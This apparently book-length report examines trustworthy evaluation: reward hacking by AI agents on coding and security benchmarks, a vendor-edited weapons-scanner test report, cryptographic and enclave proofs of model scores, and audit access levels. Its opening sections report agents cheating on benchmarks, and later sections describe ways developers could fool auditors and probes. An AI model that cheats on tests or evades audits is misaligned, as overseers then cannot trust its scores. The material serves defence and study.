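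The rules in the prompt should be clear, and evaluators should enforce them. CAISI originally told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about a security hole, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. Its new rule allows the download but forbids looking up analyses of the hole or code that exploits it. Rules alone aren't enough. In Kouremetis's experiment, strict instructions with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

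Finally, CAISI wants each benchmark to specify what agents may use. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned of the difference only from transcripts the others had posted. Scores from the two set-ups aren't comparable, even if no agent cheats.

### What maintainers have changed

Terminal-Bench has changed the most. Its leaderboard now requires a full record of every successful run. An AI judge reviews the records, runs that involve reward hacking score zero, and submitters can challenge a finding. Artificial Analysis, which publishes its own index of coding agents, has also scored flagged Terminal-Bench runs as zero since August 2026, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

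The third version of Terminal-Bench also fixes the design flaw that BenchJack's repairs could not. The agent works in one container, and the harness copies its finished files into another for grading. Before accepting a new task, the maintainers have an agent try to cheat on it. They still allow internet access, arguing that real work needs it, but tell agents not to search for solutions. They call this instruction "surprisingly effective" but give no figures.

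Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. Its version numbers now show whether users need to rerun their agents, only regrade old results, or do nothing. Regrading is possible because the harness keeps the agents' finished files.

Other maintainers have made smaller changes. SWE-bench's maintainers plan to run their similarity check on every submission and ask for an explanation if more than 20% of the fixes match exactly. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. New benchmarks are starting to include some of these safeguards. The one in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps the test data away from the agent and has a separate agent compute the score.

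Separate containers restrict the agent but not the company that submits it. If a submitter hides the solutions inside its agent, as OpenBlock did, the grading container receives a correct file and passes it. The record of the run may show that the agent did no work, but the submitter produces that record on its own computers and could alter it unless special hardware or cryptography prevents this.

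## The Evolv weapons scanner: a test report its maker helped edit

A report on a fair, correctly recorded test can still mislead if the vendor helps edit it. Evolv Express is a walk-through weapons scanner that stadiums and schools use in place of metal detectors. Its maker, Evolv, says the scanner uses AI to tell weapons from phones and keys, so people don't have to empty their pockets. In 2021 Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said the scanner had signatures for "all the weapons that are out there".

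### The stadium test

That year Evolv had the scanner tested by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4 runs what it calls operational exercises, in which outside security professionals watch a product in use and score it. NCS4 then publishes a report to help venues decide what to buy.

Most of what the public knows about this test comes from more than 1,000 pages of documents obtained by IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the test. A draft agreement named Evolv as "sponsor" at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs said was about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each.

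Evolv wrote much of the scoring sheet too. NCS4 sent Evolv a template on 12 July 2021, and Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later. In August, Daniel Ward, the NCS4 director in charge, called the draft "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. Evolv delivered the final version the day before the test. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to any of the criteria.

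The test took place on 27 October 2021, as fans arrived for a Columbus Crew soccer match in Ohio. The three evaluators were a retired Secret Service agent and two security representatives, one from live events and one from professional sport. Evolv says in a post on its website that it "didn't get to pick" them. The evaluators scored each item from 0 (fails the requirement) to 3 (meets it, with nothing to improve). Nothing in IPVM's account suggests that anyone tampered with the measurements.

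### From one draft to two reports

NCS4 circulated a draft report in December. Richard Abraham, the Evolv executive who managed the process, replied that the results "appear lower than expected". On 18 January 2022 Evolv sent a spreadsheet that described several scores as "a bit low", and the next day it began marking up the report with tracked changes.

BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that an Evolv employee's deletions in the 19 January version of the report included the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected", a statement that the system was "incapable of detecting every knife", and the knife score of 1.3 out of 3.

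On 24 January Evolv returned two documents, one for publication and one to keep private. More drafts followed, for a total of at least 14. In February Abraham changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and other harmless items would produce false alerts. The evaluators had not tested large harmless items such as laptops, which schools have particular trouble with.

The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked whether NCS4 could delete the 2.3 score for the audible alarm, and NCS4 left it in. But a 2.0 that Evolv had complained about, for a feature called "Sensitivity Setting What-If Analysis", became "N/A" in the published version.

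### What the public version left out

The public report came out on 23 March 2022. It had 25 pages, while the one Evolv withheld had 52, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. The table compares the two reports on the points that matter most to a buyer.

| | Withheld report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | 1.3 out of 3; 58% detected | part of an average of 2.7 |
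| Micro-compact pistols | 92% detected | part of the same average |
| Evaluators' advice | be fully transparent with potential customers | omitted |

The 58% comes from 24 walk-throughs with large knives, of which the scanner missed ten. IPVM gives the overall rate as 53%, and some knives got through every time. If the 24 passes were independent, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 76%. Even at 76%, the scanner would miss about one large knife in four. The scanner was running at one of its highest sensitivity settings, so a venue using a lower one could expect worse detection.

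NBC Chicago reports that the scanner also missed micro-compact handguns on two passes. Two misses in 24 or 25 passes would give the 92% detection rate in the withheld report. IPVM says that rate fell short of the test's own criterion. An evaluator noted that detection had been 100% before "additional rigors", so the rate under the harder conditions must have been below 92%.

NCS4's original draft also included an evaluator's comment that the scanner was "unable to detect any non-ferrous metals", such as aluminium and lead. According to IPVM, Evolv successfully pushed to have the comment deleted.

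None of this required a false number. The public report combined eight weapon scores into one average of 2.7. If knives scored 1.3, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. The overall score, 2.84, is even less informative because it covers 41 functional areas. One was whether a tablet shows a red icon when it has a connectivity problem, which IPVM found counted as much as detecting knives. If all 41 areas had equal weight, a knife score of zero would have lowered the overall score only to 2.81.

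The evaluators had therefore measured the weakness well enough to warn customers about it, and had recommended doing so. A customer who read only the public version saw averages that were correct but hid the weakness.

### Evolv's and NCS4's replies

NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv "did not make direct edits to the report" and that the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback. It said that it kept control of the original document and did not alter individual ratings, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. It also said that it removed the "what-if" score because the evaluators had not observed that feature adequately. IPVM points out that all three evaluators had rated the feature in the original draft.

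NCS4 may well have had the final say, but the published account could still be incomplete. NCS4 once said on its website that vendors saw the draft "to review for accuracy", which hardly covers removing the knife results. NCS4's *Operational Exercise* now describes the exercise as a service to vendors and lists them among the reviewers of the draft.

NCS4 also said that its reports are records of observation and "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Yet on the day of publication, Evolv promoted this one as "third party validation" from "a trusted, fully independent third party". Evolv disclosed in its press release that the criteria "were developed in cooperation with the NCS4", but did not mention the payment or the edits.

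Loof maintained that Evolv had never requested changes to the scores, although she herself had asked for one to be deleted. The company did not dispute the withheld findings. It mainly argued that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past security, and that customers and prospective customers could read the full report under a non-disclosure agreement.

This is a good reason to conceal which knives got through, details the BBC also withheld, but a weaker reason to conceal the overall detection rate. Learning that the scanner often misses knives might encourage an attacker, but a school needs to know this to decide whether to search bags as well. The confidential version helps only buyers who ask for it. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request*, an online form, offers it to "qualified security professionals with direct responsibility for deployment".

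The findings became public when the full report was released to IPVM by mistake in response to a public-records request in 2022, according to NBC Chicago. The university later refused to give NBC a copy.

### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022, the month the edited report appeared, the school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools. On 31 October, a student at Proctor High School stabbed another student several times. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* cites a source at the school who had seen security footage of the attacker walking through the $3.7 million system. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives the knife's length as seven inches and the BBC as more than nine, which may be because one figure is for the blade and the other for the whole knife.

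School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. The district eventually replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but said it couldn't afford to do the same at the other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives on students, each time because of a tip.

In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for its customers. This was separate from the change at Utica, and the 50% figure does not apply to it. Evolv warned that the new setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

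Frequent false alarms make a scanner much less convenient. In Dorchester County, Maryland, Evolv's scanners flagged 33,515 of 145,460 scans over seven months. Only 123 of those alarms, about one in 270, were for weapons.

### Whether buyers relied on the report

No public evidence shows that Utica, or any other buyer, relied on the edited report before purchase. NCS4 published it on 23 March, so if Utica's board decided earlier that month, the published report can't have influenced it. The superintendent, Brian Nolan, said an investigation after the stabbing found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". This suggests the district hadn't known about the withheld results, but it doesn't show what the board had read.

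The stadium test had revealed the weakness a year before the stabbing, but the full report might not have prevented the attack. The board might have bought the scanners anyway, mainly to find guns, or the attacker might have found another way to bring in a knife.

Evolv used the score to promote itself. George told investors on an earnings call that 2.84 was the highest score among comparable systems. Some customers had better evidence of their own. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action As Weapons Detection Company Hopes*, Cera and Koppelman quote a safety director in the Madera school district who had police officers walk through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied with the results. The article is favourable to Evolv, and an investment fund linked to the article's publisher owned shares in the company.

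### The FTC case and the lawsuits

On 26 November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv and announced a settlement. The case concerned the company's marketing claims, and the FTC did not charge Evolv for editing the test report itself. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the two counts. The first alleged that Evolv made false or unsupported claims about how well the scanner worked. The second alleged that it promoted the NCS4 report as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored the luncheons.

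The edits therefore mattered because Evolv had called the report independent. If it had disclosed its role, the second count would have been much harder to bring. The complaint also alleged that misrepresentations about the scanner's capabilities had induced customers to buy it. This allegation covers far more than the NCS4 report, and no court ruled on it because the parties settled.

Evolv paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*, its interim chief executive, Mike Ellenbogen, said the inquiry was about "past marketing language". A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. The order forbids only claims that are misleading or unsupported, though NBC Chicago described it as a ban on any statements about weapons detection, false alarms or test results. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated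 Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires evidence gathered and evaluated "in an objective manner" by qualified people.

The order let some schools that had signed contracts between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 cancel them. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more scanners. Utica had bought its system just before that period began. Evolv estimated that eligible customers accounted for about 4% of its recurring revenue. Several districts told reporters they would keep their scanners.

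Shareholders also sued Evolv, which agreed in principle in August 2025 to settle their class action for $15 million, almost all of it covered by insurance. The allegations concerned the product, testing, contracts and accounting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026), so the sum doesn't show how much the edited report cost Evolv. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for 24 September. Evolv (2026) wrote in its August 2026 quarterly filing that it was still cooperating with a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation into its marketing. The Justice Department had dropped the company from a separate investigation related to its accounts a year earlier.

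A second group of shareholder suits led to a proposed settlement that requires Evolv's board to discuss compliance with the FTC order at least once a year and the company to have a procedure for reporting suspected breaches of its marketing policy (*Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement*, 2026). The court scheduled the final hearing for 21 October 2026.

### What a fixed pass mark would have changed

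The test had no numerical pass mark for knives. The scanner only had to be "capable of detecting" steel and other ferrous knives more than five inches long, and one that catches half of them arguably meets that requirement. The investigators in the eye-disease trial, by contrast, set their minimum sensitivity before they saw any results.

Suppose NCS4 had required a detection rate of 90%. A scanner with a true rate of 90% would catch 14 or fewer of 24 knives only about once in 20,000 tests, so Evolv Express, which caught 14, would clearly have failed. The plan should also have set the number of passes. A scanner with a true rate of 90% has an 8% chance of catching all 24 knives, so even a perfect result would not have shown with 95% confidence that the rate was above 90%. Showing that would take at least 29 passes without a miss.

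But a pass mark doesn't help buyers if the vendor can keep a failure out of the report. According to IPVM, the micro-compact pistol test had a pass mark and the scanner failed to meet it, yet the public saw only the average of eight scores. A vendor that sets its own pass marks can also set them low. Evolv's scanner would have passed on knives if the company had chosen 50%.

Publishing the protocol before the test would have let buyers see how low the bar was, that laptops were missing, and that a connectivity icon counted as much as a knife. They could also have spotted later changes. Early drafts specified blades from under four inches to over six, but after the test the wording became "knives".

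Releasing the full report would have revealed the missed knives and pistols, whatever the criteria were. NCS4 could have removed the makes and models but kept the number of passes, the number of misses, the sensitivity setting and the evaluators' advice. A school that read those details would have known it needed another way to find knives.

Outside organisations have since tested Evolv Express, including a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025. Evolv lists these tests on its website, but only authorised bodies can see the laboratory's report, and customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to see a 2024 test that Evolv commissioned.

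## Cryptographic and hardware proofs that a score is real

Buyers of the Evolv scanner had to rely on a summary of a test they couldn't inspect. Customers of commercial AI models are in a similar position, because the developer keeps the model's weights secret and outsiders can't rerun the test on them. Cryptography and special hardware can remove part of the need for trust by letting a developer show that a specific model got a given score on a given test set, without publishing the model.

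### Commitments, proofs and sealed computers

A cryptographic commitment lets the owner of a file fix its contents now and reveal them later. The owner runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing one pixel or one weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. When the owner reveals the file, anyone can recompute the code and see whether the file has changed. If the file is short, an outsider could work out its contents early by hashing every possibility, such as the roughly one million possible lists of 20 yes-or-no answers, and finding the match. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random number before hashing.

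A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, write the computation as F(x, w), where x is public and w is private. In a model test, x is the question and w is the weights. The proof works roughly like this:

1. The developer runs the model and records every intermediate number in a huge grid.
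2. Simple equations link the cells. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, for example, the grid includes a remainder r, with 2a + c = 2c·b + r and r at least 0 but less than 2c. If a is 17 and c is 5, this gives 39 = 30 + 9, so b is 3.
3. The developer turns the grid into polynomials, mixes in random values to hide the weights, and commits to the result.
4. The checker tests the equations at random points.

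Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If one cell breaks a rule, the two sides of an equation are no longer the same polynomial. With a degree of one million and 2^124 possible points, the chance of missing the difference at one random point is below 10^−31. The developer calculates the points from a hash of its own commitments, so it can't pick convenient ones and the checker doesn't have to be present.

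A trusted execution environment, or enclave, relies on hardware instead. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a small, encrypted computer inside another computer. It is meant to keep the outer computer's owner from reading or changing anything inside. The chip hashes the firmware and program it has loaded and signs the hashes with a key that can't leave the chip. In remote attestation, a distant user checks that signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with those of a program they trust.

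### From the tested model to the deployed one

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented the first end-to-end system for proving evaluation results on many kinds of model. They used public test sets but suggested hashing private ones. With a hashed test set, an evaluation could go like this:

1. The evaluator collects and labels the test set and publishes its hash.
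2. The developer publishes a hash of the finished weights.
3. The evaluator reveals the test set, and the developer runs the model on it.
4. For each item, the developer proves that the model with the published hash gives the recorded answer.
5. The developer combines these proofs into one that ties the score, say 944 out of 1,000, to both hashes.
6. A customer who later gets a suspicious answer challenges the developer to prove that the model with the same hash produced it.

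In step 5, the developer could instead publish all the separate proofs in a bundle. This exposes every answer, which a rival could use to train a copy, but it also lets outsiders calculate accuracy for each group of people. A deployer should prefer the bundle where possible, because a single proven average can hide a weakness, as the average in the public Evolv report did.

Customers can challenge a random sample of replies instead of every one. If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching it, by the same arithmetic as for canaries. The provider has to send each reply before it knows whether anyone will challenge it, so it can't use the promised model only for the replies that will be checked.

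### What the proofs cost

In 2024 these proofs were practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues' language model had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token (a word or part of one) took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB key file. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken one machine 32 days, though checking each proof took less than three seconds.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended these proofs to training. In their scheme, the developer commits to the training data and the weights, proves that training on those data produced those weights, and can then prove the answer to any question about either. An auditor could ask whether the training data contain any of the test images. Such an audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) brings proofs of training to language models with up to 13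 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token challenge took 131 seconds for the largest model, but a full training run involves vastly more text.

Proofs of a model's answers have improved much faster. They are no longer computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, though *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described them that way as recently as April 2026. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that proving 1,000 tokens from the test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, had previously taken 14.3 hours. At FlashProve's rate,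 it takes about nine seconds.

The table compares FlashProve with a system that Solberg published the same month in *Sable* (2026). The FlashProve speeds and costs are from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
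| Proving speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens a second | about 44 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The overhead ratios use different baselines. FlashProve's baseline is an ordinary fast server, while Sable's is Solberg's own software for running the same whole-number version of the model.

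At these speeds, cost is no longer a good reason to leave a short benchmark's answers unproven. One H100 chip could prove all the answers to a 10,000-question benchmark in about 26 hours, if each question filled FlashProve's 1,024-token window. Checking each proof takes 21 seconds on a single thread, so 24 parallel threads could check them all in about two and a half hours. Proving every reply to customers would still be far too expensive for most providers, but proving one in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the computing bill.

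FlashProve is much less useful for longer tests. According to Solberg, each proof by default checks only the model's most likely next token, which suits a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't verify random sampling, which chatbots commonly use, and an agent that works for hours would soon exceed the window. Sable covers whole replies, including sampling, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, its proofs leak a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model. One 10,000-question benchmark would use half that number, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

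The software can also contain mistakes. Proof systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12, so a badly designed check could accept a wrong total that wraps to the same value as the correct one. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's security, but Pogorelec notes that there is no guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

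### Is it really the same model?

Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. A hash of the weights does much to solve this, but FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of the model, whereas providers normally serve a floating-point one. The two versions don't always produce the same output. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals.

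The match would be exact if a provider served the whole-number version to everyone. If it serves the ordinary version, the proven score belongs to a slightly different model from the one users get, and rounding may cause an honest provider to fail a challenge.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the computation the provider actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. The commitment also covers hidden instructions and the sampling rule, because a provider can make a product worse without changing the weights. This approach gives a weaker guarantee, since at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending whole requests to a cheaper model, would exceed that limit. The system is also at an early stage, and one proof for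 a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

### Tests inside an enclave

Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves to run tests when the auditor and developer don't trust each other. The auditor uploads encrypted test code and data, the developer uploads encrypted weights, and neither can see what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the result to hashes of the model, code and data. Later, another enclave loads the model for customers, stops if its hash doesn't match, and returns each answer with a signature that links it to the test result.

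Schnabl and colleagues tried this in enclaves on Amazon's servers with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference arose because the enclaves had no graphics processor. The same work cost $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, so the enclave itself only about doubled the price. With graphics processors that support enclaves, they expect the total overhead to be as little as five times, which would be far cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof.

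The weights had to be compressed to four bits each to fit in the enclave's limited memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. A developer can get a signed record that the compressed model came from the uncompressed one, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well, so the deployer should check that the test covered the version it will use.

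Song objects that hardware proofs shift trust to the chip maker's keys, firmware and defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Schnabl and colleagues also list active attacks and memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker may reach protected data by an unguarded route. These weaknesses are more serious in an audit if the company under test owns the machine, since it has both physical access and a motive to attack it. Using someone else's data centre helps, although in this prototype Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the data centre.

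Running the test on chips from several makers would make a result harder to fake, but then breaking the security of any one maker's chip could leak the model and the test data. If researchers later find a flaw in a chip, they may not be able to tell whether anyone has already used it to forge a result.

A regulator or a large customer would have to insist before an unwilling company used either method. Godinot and colleagues note that cryptographic audits typically need the company's active cooperation, and even their lighter method, private retrieval, requires it.

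### A valid proof of a worthless score

The ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained on random labels correctly classified 9.8% of unaltered images and 100% of hypocritically altered ones. If its developer hashed the weights and the 10,000 altered images, then published a zero-knowledge proof that the model classified every altered image correctly, the proof would be valid. An enclave would sign the same result, because the model did give the right label for every file.

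The proof covers the calculation of the score from those files, but not how the files' contents were produced. Later challenges don't expose manipulated files either. A customer who gets nine wrong answers out of ten can demand proof that the answers came from the tested model, and the developer can supply it every time.

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulated training data among the attacks their system doesn't stop.

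### Which envelope to seal first

The order of the commitments can rule out some of this manipulation, because an attacker needs the model to tailor an image to it, and a developer needs the test to train on it.

| Order | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator seals the test set before the model exists, but the developer has seen it | images tailored to that model | training on the test |
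| The developer seals the model, then someone with the weights prepares the test | training on the test | images tailored to that model |
| The evaluator seals a secret test set, the developer trains and seals the model, and the evaluator then reveals the test | both | alterations that transfer from other models, and an unrepresentative test set |

Secrecy matters as much as the order. A developer who supplies the test images could hide a faint mark in each one that encodes its label, let the evaluator seal the set, and then train the model to read the marks. The images would be unaltered since sealing and not tailored to an existing model, but the score wouldn't show whether the model can classify unmarked images. A hash can't show whether the developer saw the images first, so someone independent has to collect them and keep them secret.

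The dates on the hashes can also mislead. A developer could finish a model in January, help tailor the test images in February, and publish the model's hash in March as if it were new. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' proof of training could prevent this by using random numbers from a public, timestamped source to set the order of the training data. If the source published those numbers after the evaluator sealed the test, the final weights can't have existed when the test was sealed. A complete proof of this kind is not yet feasible for a large language model.

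Even then, the developer could have trained a nearly identical model in January, tailored the images to it, and relied on them to work on the real model too. Tao and Chen found that hypocritical examples transferred easily between ordinarily trained image classifiers, and a model with the same design and training data should be an especially good substitute.

To look for such alterations, an inspector needs the original camera files and some of the sealed images. The evaluator can reveal those images without revealing the rest if it first hashes every image, hashes the resulting codes together in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that final code. To reveal one image out of 10,000, it releases the image and 14 of the other codes, and anyone can check that together they produce the published code.

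A company could still seal many samples and open only the most flattering one, like the lender that keeps drawing samples until one passes. To prevent this, the evaluator should record every sealed test and every attempt in a public log before anyone sees a score. It could also seal a large pool of items and use public random numbers, published after the model's hash, to choose which ones count.

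These methods don't make an unrepresentative test set representative. If a melanoma test set contains almost no women with dark skin, sealing it only keeps it that way. South and colleagues suggest proving separate facts about a private test set, so an evaluator could prove, for example, that it includes 300 photographs labelled as showing dark skin. The customer would still have to trust whoever wrote the labels and know to ask about skin colour.

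## How much access and independence outside auditors need

Cryptographic proofs still depend on an independent person to collect the test data, label it and keep it secret. That person also has to find what the company has left out. How well they can do so depends on what the company lets them see and who pays them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of the most advanced AI companies by how much the auditor has to take on trust, and call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

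| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Nearly everything the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The areas it didn't sample resemble those it did, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
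| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The chips and cryptographic tools are sound, and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

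An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. It would probably miss a company giving the auditor a more cautious model than the one its customers use, because the auditor takes the company's word for which model is being tested. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the tested model is the deployed one and reruns some of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. But the company could still hide a model by not mentioning it. At AAL-3, the auditor can see every major training run and catch most concealment, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring.

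Only AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at this level can rule out material deception. That is too strong if taken literally, since they also list things that could defeat it, such as chips altered before delivery.

For now, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving its auditor, so neither reliably protects against fraud.

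### Why the top two levels are not ready

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The hardest part of an audit is knowing that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature or carry out a model's weights on a USB stick, and neither leaves much of a trace. Compute accounting, in which the auditor adds up what all the company's chips were doing, partly addresses this. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 95% of their time over a year. The missing 5% would be enough to run 20,000 chips for three months. The auditor can't rule out a hidden model, but can set an upper bound on its size. Brundage and colleagues also suggest bounties for whistleblowers, who may know about things that never appear in a log.

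Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence an auditor needs is often what the company most wants to protect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Proofs of a model's answers have since become much easier to produce, but an auditor at these levels also needs proof of how the company used the rest of its computers.

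Audit findings also go out of date quickly. A company can change a model's hidden instructions, its filters or the tools it may use without changing the weights, so an accurate audit may become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse automatically after a major change. They also suggest placing auditors permanently inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

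### What an auditor gains from seeing inside a model

Companies resist giving auditors deep access, so it matters how much that access improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors using small neural networks called probes. They varied each probe's size (compute), the number of queries it could use (data) and how much information it received from inside the tested model (access), then compared the results. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score behind the answer, then the activations (the numbers that a network's hidden layers produce), one layer at a time from the output back towards the input.

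One task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's real response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers on synthetic data, and used about 1,050 of them to train the probe and 240 to test it. For each query, the simulated developer returned the model's response to the most similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. A lender doing this would hide its refusal of one applicant by sending the auditor its approval of a similar applicant.

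The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The totals in the table are approximate because they are sums of the average gains that Goyal and colleagues report.

| What the auditor sees | Average score |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | 0.58 |
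| Also the last hidden layer | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | 0.64 |
| Also the first hidden layer | 0.69 |

No amount of data or compute helped an auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers, because "approved" looks the same for every applicant. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and probably keeps more information about it, so a probe can detect when that layer's activations don't fit the applicant in the query. When the auditor had access to these activations, more data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but a bigger probe rarely helped.

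An average of 0.69 is still weak, because a probe at that level would score the honest response as more suspicious in about three pairs out of ten. The average includes probes that had only one query per model to learn from, so those with more queries did better.

A company could also evade this probe by running a different, fairer model on the right input, because the probe would detect no mismatch between the activations and the query. An auditor with the real weights could rerun the query and compare the answers, but Goyal and colleagues left access to weights for future work.

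Internal access mattered much less for measuring fairness. Here the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 classifiers and between 4 and 100 queries at a time. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The auditor can calculate the gap from the model's answers alone, so the main problem is having too few of them. With 50 yes-or-no answers per group, the standard error of the gap can be as high as 0.10. Reducing it to 0.01 could take 5,000 answers per group.

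Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company unwilling to open up its model could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. For a fairness audit, that would be a poor substitute if the company might be lying, because the fairness experiment assumes honest answers. An auditor who accepts it also needs a separate way to check the company's honesty, such as canaries or public queries.

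These classifiers take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 parameters, so their exact scores are weak evidence about commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues' third task, which used probes to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, is closer to those systems. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. Nearly all of the gain came from the layer closest to the output, whereas in the manipulation task the layer closest to the input also helped a lot. Even probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. The study is decent evidence that access to outputs alone can be too little, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which layers a company must reveal.

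### A flattering model that survives inspection

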